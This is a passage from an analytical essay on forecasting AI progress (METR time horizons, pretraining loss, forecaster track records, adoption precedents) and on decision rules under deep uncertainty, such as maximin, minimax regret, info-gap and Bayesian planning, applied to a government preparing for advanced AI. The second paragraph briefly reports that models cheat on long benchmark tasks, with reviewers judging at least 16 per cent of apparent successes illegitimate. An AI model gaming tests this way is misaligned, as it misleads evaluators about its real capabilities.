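Extending that line by a year would have given a forecast of about 2.7 hours for early 2026. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours, more than four times as long. Growth stayed exponential but became faster. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current fit for models since 2023 has a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, with a range of about fivefold to elevenfold across the interval. The trend was still right on the point that mattered most to a planner in 2025, which was that progress would not stall.

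METR's doubling time for AI time horizons is better established than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models also cheat, and Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

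The meaning of a horizon outside the test is less certain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that this gap is widening, which would mean that horizons are growing more slowly outside the test than in it. That is a more serious problem for forecasting than a constant gap, which would leave the doubling time the same in both settings.

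METR's latest work partly supports that objection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from a new set of tests, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

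### A trend that bent

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster with the first four years of data would have predicted a drop of about 0.02 for 2026 and would have had little reason to expect a larger one.

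The estimated size of the bend depends on how the curve is fitted. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the code sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that explanation.

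People also disagree about the cause. AI may have begun to speed up AI research, in which case the new rate might last or even increase. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, the curve should flatten when the backlog runs out. Both explanations fit the data points published so far, but they imply very different values for 2027.

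Techkoll reports that the early 2026 bend is also missing from two general measures of capability, METR's index and a similar one from the research group Epoch AI, which both combine results from many tests. Both indices had accelerated earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in its index at 90 per cent, starting in April 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's loss curve barely moved in that period. Mowshowitz reads it as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart.

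Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss and capability indices can diverge because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A planner would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and 2025 by watching only loss, and the bend in 2026 by watching only the capability indices.

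### How often technology trends jump

History gives a rough idea of how often technological progress jumps ahead of its earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, examines 37 technology trends. The group measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at once. The first nuclear weapons, for example, raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as several thousand years of earlier progress would have. The others included the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and a ceramic that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier materials.

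The group looked at many of the 37 trends because somebody had suggested that they contained a jump, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower than ten events in 37 trends. Most of the trends also ran for decades or centuries, which makes the chance in any one year small. Still, the sample shows that very large jumps happen, and a planner cannot rule one out by pointing to a smooth curve.

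OpenAI's loss curve is a much milder case. Nine months of progress at the new rate equal a little over five years at the old one, and the improvement came over several models. A planner who checks only for sudden jumps would not count it as a break, yet a forecast made at the end of 2025 would already be badly wrong.

### The forecasters' record

The largest test of forecasters on these questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Tetlock was one of its researchers. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part worked through 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about human extinction by 2100. They forecast in four stages and earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

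By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Three were about AI benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

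| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A low probability alone does not show that a forecast was poor, because a careful forecaster who spreads probability across many possible scores gives each one a small share. But on all four questions the forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts. They were not pessimistic about technology in general, since both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did.

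Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both easily outperformed the public. Individually, though, they did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but still did not clearly beat the formula. One reason is that many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and extending the trend works well for both.

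The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. When the eighth round opened in April 2026, METR's longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel seems to have extrapolated, deliberately or not, from an outdated trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's trend in early 2025. The newer doubling time of 129 days would have given nearly six hours.

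Forecasters underestimated AI most in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving one of the seven, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd, a member of the panel who had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave AI a 7 per cent chance of doing so by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

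The median expert in the April 2026 round gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Under the survey's demanding definition, the system must outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on nearly all non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. News reports tend to omit that condition, but including it puts the chance of AGI by 2050 closer to 40 per cent than 50. Questions about what panellists will think are also easy to misread. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes one whose results were first presented in a misleading form and later needed correcting.

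Other people have forecast change that was too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. Only the Olympiad gold medal came true. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete by 2021;
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on AI writing 90 per cent of code by 2025;
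- Elon Musk, on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025.

Todd judges the company leaders less harshly. Someone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have predicted the past year and a half well. The two scorecards differ partly because the ledger covers the loudest claims, while Todd concentrates on recent, numerical ones. But three of the ledger's four misses concern what AI would do in workplaces, while most of the forecasts that proved too slow concern test scores. Hinton was wrong about radiologists even though image recognition improved enormously.

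### Electricity and the internet as precedents

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, at about the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, however quickly the models improve. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not mean that AI will matter little.

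Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new methods from the products people build with them, the first use of those products, and the slow reorganisation of work around them, each of which moves at its own speed. Factories are the standard example. The first central power stations opened in the 1880s, but factory owners who only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around small motors at each machine and retrained managers and workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence. They add that benchmarks such as bar exam questions exaggerate how close AI is to doing a lawyer's job, because the job consists of other tasks.

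Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is itself a reference-class forecast, based on perhaps half a dozen cases. Some evidence since then supports it. As Todd acknowledges, most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. By Todd's figures, AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was more than the 4 per cent most panellists had expected but still a small share.

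Spending has moved much faster. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario meant to show an especially rapid path to AGI, had the leading AI company earning 38 billion dollars a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at about 65 billion. These rapid sales suggest that the early stages of adoption are moving faster than the precedents. They don't refute the argument about reorganisation, because a company can buy access for every employee long before it changes how anyone works.

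In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming this will lead to superintelligence. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they ask governments to use the time this allows to reform institutions and build resilience. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is consistent with METR's November results.

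The analogy with electricity has two weak points. First, AI can write the software and draft the new procedures that reorganisation requires, which electric motors could not do for factories, so reorganisation, the slowest stage, might take less time. This objection becomes much stronger if the chasm closes. Second, the precedent is a better guide to productivity than to misuse, because it concerns beneficial use by organisations with something to lose. A criminal who wants to automate fraud has no regulator to satisfy and little to reorganise, and may adopt a new model within days.

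Experts are divided about whether electricity is the right comparison. In the April 2026 round, the panel estimated how AI's impact by 2040 would rank among past technologies. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that it would match a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave another 35 per cent to a larger impact, with 24 per cent for the level of agriculture and 11 per cent for the level of the rise of humans.

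### Short-run measures and social effects

A forecast of METR's time horizon one year ahead could easily be wrong by a factor of four. It is still useful to a government trying to predict which examinations or security checks AI will be able to pass next year, because the direction of change is fairly certain and the size of past errors is known. Forecasters can make similar forecasts for any frequently measured quantity, such as benchmark scores, prices, revenue or the share of employees who use AI. They can use each new measurement to correct their forecasts, as Todd did after noticing at the end of 2025 that progress had stayed on the faster trend.

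Forecasts of social effects get almost no such corrections. In the panel's ninth round, experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the question concerned the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population. Amodei has put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 25 per cent. In the tenth round, which covered benefits, panellists thought rapid AI progress could add ten years to life expectancy, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. There are no earlier cases of rapid AI progress to compare with these numbers.

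The institute found no significant correlation in the 2022 tournament between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, so a good short-run record does not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of argument, with rewards for persuading the other side, barely changed either group's views. The institute has since begun to collect risk forecasts from AI models, which approach superforecasters in accuracy on ordinary questions, but nobody can yet score the models' forecasts of catastrophes either.

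*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the industry benefits from promises about a vague and distant future, because they are nearly impossible to verify now and can keep attracting investment for years without being proven wrong. This criticism is fair for claims with no date or definition, including confident assurances that nothing much will happen. It applies less to the panel, which specifies both.

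The next large set of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and experts a 9 per cent chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The results will show how well people forecast AI over eight years. They will be a much weaker test of a forecast that gives a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2050, because reaching 2030 without a catastrophe is almost as likely if the true chance is 2 per cent as if it is 0.2 per cent.

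## Choosing between plans without agreed probabilities

A government whose forecasters cannot agree on a probability still has to choose a plan. Some decision theorists argue that it needs no special method, because anyone who chooses consistently already acts on probabilities, whether or not they can state them.

### Savage's claim and Ellsberg's urn

The American statistician Leonard Savage made this argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He inferred people's beliefs from the bets they prefer. Someone who would rather have a bet that pays 100 dollars if England bats first in a cricket match than one that pays the same if Australia does evidently thinks England more likely to bat first. Savage set out rules that such preferences should obey, and proved that anyone who obeys them all chooses as if they had given every outcome a probability and picked the option with the highest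 expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by those probabilities. Knight's unmeasurable uncertainties would then be measurable, at least for each person separately.

Much of the proof relies on the *sure-thing principle*. If two options give the same result in some future, that future should not affect the choice between them. A town comparing two flood barriers that would both hold in a mild winter can ignore mild winters.

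Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), challenged the principle with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People first choose between winning $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and winning $100 if it is black. They then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Very often they choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second.

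No probabilities fit both preferences. Red has a one in three chance, so preferring red to black implies that black has a lower chance. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black has a higher chance than red, since yellow wins under both bets. These preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because the second choice is the first with 100 dollars for yellow added to both bets.

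Ellsberg put the question to colleagues informally, not in a controlled experiment, then explained the conflict and let them think again. The economist Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's rules, while the decision theorist Howard Raiffa broke them and felt guilty. Others, including Savage himself, decided on reflection that they wanted to break them. Ellsberg said he had been reluctant to test Savage again. The later laboratory evidence is less clear-cut. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the odds at which people became indifferent between the two kinds of bet, and found aversion to unknown odds "only as a secondary phenomenon".

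Ellsberg thought that people care about the quality of their information as well as the odds it suggests. He called poor quality *ambiguity* and expected it wherever evidence is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, for example about the results of research and development. Knight had made a similar point, but he conceded that an ignorant bettor must assume even chances, which does not match what people told Ellsberg. Savage admitted that he felt surer of some probabilities than of others and that his theory could not express this.

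### A table and four rules

Several decision rules don't need probabilities. To compare them, suppose a government is deciding how much to prepare its hospitals, power grid and benefit offices for advanced AI. It can wait, hedge by training staff and building some backup systems, or build the full set of defences now. The invented scores below show each option's net benefit to the public if AI progress slows, continues at its recent pace or jumps.

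| Plan | Slow | Continued | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | −100 |
| Hedge | 70 | 60 | −20 |
| Build fully | 20 | 50 | 10 |

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed *maximin*, a rule that compares only the worst result of each plan and selects the plan whose worst result is best. The worst results here are −100, −20 and 10, so the rule selects building fully, whose worst result is 10.

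A much older rule, from Laplace, treats all the futures as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The averages are 13.3 for waiting, 36.7 for hedging and 26.7 for building fully, so the government hedges.

*Minimax regret* compares each plan with the best one available in the same future. The difference between their scores is the plan's regret. If progress is abrupt, the best available score is 10 and waiting has a regret of 110, its maximum. Building fully has a maximum regret of 80, which occurs when progress is slow and the government scores 20 instead of 100. The maximum for hedging is 30. Under this rule, the government chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which is again hedging.

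The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each plan by a weighted average of its best and worst results, with more weight on the best reflecting greater optimism. With a weight of 0.8 on the best result, waiting scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 60, hedging scores 52 and building fully scores 42, so the government waits. But nothing in the problem fixes the weight at 0.8. Under the same rule, the government would build fully if the weight were below 0.6, hedge if it were between 0.6 and about 0.73, and wait if it were higher.

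Each of the three plans is therefore best under at least one of these four respectable rules. None of the rules explains the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's urn problem, either. Each of his bets pays 100 dollars at best and nothing at worst, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule rate them all the same. Equal weights make red and black equally attractive, and the regrets are the same in both pairs of bets.

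### The worst expected value over a range

People who face the urn know exactly how many balls are red, so they are not completely ignorant. Most planners also have partial knowledge, and can usually rule out some probabilities even if they cannot settle on one. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) gives a rule for such cases. The chooser keeps every probability distribution that seems reasonable, works out each option's expected value under all of them, and ranks the options by their lowest expected values.

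The chance of drawing black from the urn could be anything from zero to two in three. A bet on red is worth 33 dollars whatever the mix, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. A bet on "black or yellow" is always worth 67 dollars, while a bet on "red or yellow" could be worth as little as 33. The rule therefore favors red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as people usually do.

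Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule by changing Savage's assumptions. In Savage's theory, mixing two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is a sure thing. They also assume a form of caution, in which someone who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much. If two-thirds of the balls in an urn are black or yellow in unknown proportions, tossing a coin to decide which of the two colors to bet on gives exactly a one-in-three chance of winning. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these conditions and a few standard ones acts as if they were ranking options by their worst expected value over some set of probabilities. The rule is the same as Savage's if the set contains one distribution, and the same as maximin if it contains every possible distribution.

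Suppose the government's advisers agree only that the chance of abrupt progress, *p*, is between 5 and 30 per cent, and that the other two futures share the rest equally. The expected values are:

- wait: 70 − 170*p*
- hedge: 65 − 85*p*
- build fully: 35 − 25*p*

All three values fall as *p* rises, so the worst case is *p* = 30 per cent. The values are then 19, 39.5 and 27.5, so the government hedges.

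The same formulas give the *break-even points*, the probabilities at which the best plan changes. Hedging beats waiting once *p* is above about 5.9 per cent, and building fully beats hedging once *p* is above 50 per cent. Two advisers who estimate *p* at 10 and 40 per cent should therefore both hedge, and they don't need to settle their disagreement to make this decision.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) recommends this kind of calculation to regulators who know the range of a cost or benefit but not the probabilities within it. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

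Break-even points can be less reliable than they look. The 5.9 per cent figure holds only if the remaining probability is split evenly between slow and continued progress. If slow progress gets four-fifths of it, hedging beats waiting only above 20 per cent. If slow progress gets two-fifths or less, hedging is better at any chance above zero. The advisers would also need to check that they agree on the split.

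### When to plan for the worst case

Maximin has drawn the harshest criticism of all these rules. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi attacked the philosopher John Rawls for building a theory of justice on it. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the flight might crash, maximin requires taking the bad job, however small the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street. Harsanyi's underlying objection was that a rule should not let behaviour depend entirely on a very unlikely event. In the government's table, maximin selects building fully even if the chance of abrupt progress is one in a billion.

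A defender of maximin can fairly answer that the air travel example concerns risk, not deep uncertainty, because the accident rate is known and tiny. But maximin can also give poor advice when no probabilities are known. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich gives an example in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007). A stranger leaves envelopes on a doorstep and lets the householder open one. One envelope holds either 201 or 202 dollars, and another may hold 2 dollars or 4 million. Under maximin, the householder should choose the first of these because its worst outcome is 199 dollars better, but few people would.

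The question matters to American regulators. Cost-benefit analysis has been central to federal rulemaking since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) observes that decision science has no agreed method for handling catastrophes of unknown probability. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews those analyses, has tried to specify when maximin is reasonable.

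Sunstein starts from conditions that Rawls set for using maximin. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One pays 100 dollars or gets you shot, and the other pays 50 dollars or gets you a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would give up the chance of the extra 50 dollars. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be credible, and Sunstein points out that this requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

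If the gains don't matter, the advice is close to trivial, because everyone would pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of disaster, but real precautions cost far more. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much the government would lose by guarding against it. A regulator can often answer both questions without probabilities. For example, a new technology might have net benefits as high as 2 billion dollars a year or as low as minus 10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, which makes little sense if the country can easily absorb the loss.

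By these criteria, maximin is a poor rule for the government's table. Building fully instead of hedging gains 30 points if progress is abrupt, but loses 50 if it is slow and 10 if it continues. If hedging scored −2,000 under abrupt progress, the case for building fully would be strong. Some advocates of precaution go further and put avoiding ruin, meaning harm with no recovery, ahead of any gain.

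Sunstein also points out that a country following maximin could spend its whole budget on possible catastrophes and have nothing left for disasters that are almost certain. For example, it might face twenty potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities and twenty terrible but less severe ones, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. He still concludes that strong protection against a possible catastrophe is reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, but he admits that no simple rule covers the hardest cases. He calls the essay's closing paragraphs a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

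### Regret and plans that are good enough

Minimax regret avoids some of this pessimism, but the plan it selects can change when someone adds an option that nobody wants. Suppose an official proposes a total ban on AI in public services, which scores −50 if progress is slow, −20 if it continues and 90 if it is abrupt. The ban raises the best available score under abrupt progress from 10 to 90. This increases the largest regret for hedging from 30 to 110, while for building fully it stays at 80. The ban's own largest regret is 150, so building fully now has the smallest and replaces hedging as the selected plan. Anyone who wanted the full programme could therefore get it selected by adding the ban to the options.

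Researchers at RAND and elsewhere often recommend *robust satisficing* instead. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough. The planner sets a standard and picks the plan that meets it across the widest range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022) is the most careful philosophical study of the idea. They find it appealing because a plan that is best under the planner's preferred estimate may be disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out. But they doubt that its present form is right.

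One problem is that measuring "the widest range" seems to require probabilities. If the government wants an expected value of at least 30, hedging meets the standard for every value of *p* between 5 and 30 per cent, waiting meets it up to about 23.5 per cent, and building fully meets it up to 20 per cent. Saying that hedging passes in all of the range, waiting in about three-quarters of it and building in three-fifths counts every percentage point equally, as if each value of *p* were equally likely. Someone who believed that would have an overall probability of 17.5 per cent, the average of the range, and could simply maximise expected value.

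Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a solution to this problem. If the evidence supports no single probability, even for an ideal reasoner, then none of the values in the range is the true one. The fractions then measure how much of the range supports a plan, not the probability of anything. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. Their solution is also hard to reconcile with the common remark in this field that probabilities are "unknown", which suggests that a true one exists. And it fails when planners count futures instead of probability distributions, because exactly one of the futures will happen.

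Mogensen and Thorstad compare probability distributions to voters to explain why a plan should be good enough under many of them rather than the best under as many as possible. Suppose 60 per cent of voters favour combining a carbon tax with subsidies and 40 per cent favour the tax alone. If the combined policy is split into two versions with different subsidies, its supporters may divide 30–30, and the tax alone wins with 40 per cent. Letting voters approve every policy they find acceptable avoids this. Planners can always split an option into many slightly different versions, so a method vulnerable to splitting is a bad one for them.

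The argument works only if the standard of acceptability is fixed. RAND's method usually defines a good result as one with low regret, often over a large set of simulated futures, so its judgments depend on which options are listed. Mogensen and Thorstad would replace low regret with an absolute standard, partly for this reason. Their second reason is that if the planet became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every plan would have zero regret, but nobody would call the result acceptable.

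Planners still have to choose the fixed standard, and their choice can change which plan comes out ahead. If plans are ranked by how many futures in the government's table they meet the standard in, building fully wins at a standard of zero, which it meets in all three, and hedging wins at a standard of 45, which it meets in two. Planners can't turn to a track record either, since nobody has yet seen the long-run results of plans chosen this way.

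### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a related method from his work on mechanical reliability. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes the central question as how wrong the data and models can be while a plan still gives an adequate result. The planner starts from a best estimate, sets a minimum requirement, and picks the plan that can still meet it with the largest error in the estimate. The planner also asks whether a plan can exploit favourable surprises.

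Suppose the government's best estimate for abrupt progress is 5 per cent and it requires an expected value of 30. The estimate can be too low by about 18 percentage points before waiting fails to meet that requirement, by 36 before hedging does and by 15 before building fully does, so hedging is the most robust plan. If the government requires less than 22.5, building fully becomes the most robust, and if it requires more than 60, waiting does. The method is useful for showing this trade-off between ambition and safety, whatever one thinks of the theory behind it.

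Ben-Haim presented info-gap theory as radically different from earlier theories of decision under uncertainty, but Sniedovich proved that its basic model is a special case of maximin. In the maximin version, the planner chooses a plan and a margin of error, and nature then chooses the worst value within that margin. The score is the size of the margin if the plan still meets the requirement, and zero if it does not. Maximising that score gives the same answer as info-gap. Ben-Haim argued that info-gap models contain no worst case because the margin has no upper limit, but the proof only needs a worst case within the margin the planner has chosen.

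Sniedovich's other objection, that the method searches outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, matters more to a planner than whether the theory is new. Suppose the best estimate for the arrival of AGI is 2035. One plan works if it arrives between 2031 and 2039 and fails in every other year. Another fails only in 2033, when a backup system is due for replacement. Info-gap theory ranks the first plan higher because it tolerates an error of four years in either direction, while the second tolerates only one. That may be sensible if the estimate is good. Under deep uncertainty, the second plan is far safer because the estimate could be decades out.

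Ben-Haim (2012) argues that robust choices sometimes also have a high probability of success. That is true where small errors are much more likely than large ones, but knowing this about the errors requires some knowledge of probabilities. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, Sniedovich equated Ben-Haim's method with an older measure called the radius of stability, which describes how far a system can move from a given point before it fails. He was still attacking the theory in *Review 2-2022* (2022), on a website headed "The rise and rise of voodoo decision making".

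### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians think all these difficulties have the same cause. Every rule that avoids probabilities still gives some futures more weight than others, but hides the weights. A government that builds fully is acting as if the chance of abrupt progress were above 50 per cent, assuming the remaining probability is split evenly across the other futures. If it stated the number, outsiders could challenge it, as Tetlock's side said in the dispute with Taleb. Harsanyi (1978) calls the Bayesian rules "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions and argues that, beyond the basic laws of probability, they need only two assumptions, one of which is the sure-thing principle.

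Breaking that principle can also cost people money. Suppose someone prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" and then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between black and red, and this person, who prefers red, would pay a dollar to switch. So whenever the ball isn't yellow, they end up with the bet they originally turned down and are a dollar poorer. They can avoid this by resolving never to switch, but then they must keep a bet they no longer want.

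A planner who has probabilities can also calculate what further research is worth. At a 20 per cent chance of abrupt progress, hedging has an expected value of 48. A government that could learn the future before choosing would expect 66, so a perfect forecast is worth 18 points. Under maximin the same forecast is worth nothing, because the worst case is a score of 10 with or without it. This makes maximin an odd rule for planners whose main problem is uncertainty about the future.

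Bayesian planning can account for doubt about a probability estimate, although the usual worry is that it relies on a single guess. If the probability is 5 per cent, waiting beats hedging by less than one point, but if it is 30 per cent, waiting does worse by more than 20. A Bayesian who finds both figures equally credible has a probability of 17.5 per cent, at which hedging wins by about 10 points, and so agrees that waiting would be reckless. The scores can also make a catastrophe as bad as the planner believes it to be. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote on climate policy, advises planners to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

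This reply is very strong for a single planner with rough but honest estimates. It answers most of the examples that critics use against expected value, and nothing in the government's table gives such a planner a reason to do anything else.

The case for using probabilities is weaker when the estimates have almost no basis. The economist Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this would not show that the dogs are well informed about traffic. The social theorist Jon Elster made a similar point about asking a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist could give a number, but it is doubtful that anyone would act on it.

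Savage's theorem also concerns one person's preferences, but a government has to act for people who disagree. Suppose one adviser puts the probability of abrupt progress at 2 per cent and another at 60. The first should want to wait and the second to build fully. Hedging is the best plan under the average of their estimates, though it is neither adviser's first choice. By the first adviser's estimate, hedging is about 3 points worse than waiting, while building fully is 32 points worse. By the second's, hedging is about 6 points worse than building fully, while waiting is 52 points worse. These comparisons are probably a better argument for hedging than the average is, because each adviser can accept them without giving up their own estimate.

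### Who writes the list of futures

All of these methods, including the Bayesian one, start with a finished table. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that decision theorists have concentrated on how to choose from such a table and have given much less advice on how to draw it up. Applied researchers have paid more attention to that task. In a simplified study of Boston's water supply, for example, analysts started with the requirement that the existing reservoirs meet demand in 95 per cent of years, then worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make them fall short. That left two futures, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough", and climate scientists had to judge only how likely each was. The drawback of such a short list is that "Too Dry" covers both mild and severe shortages.

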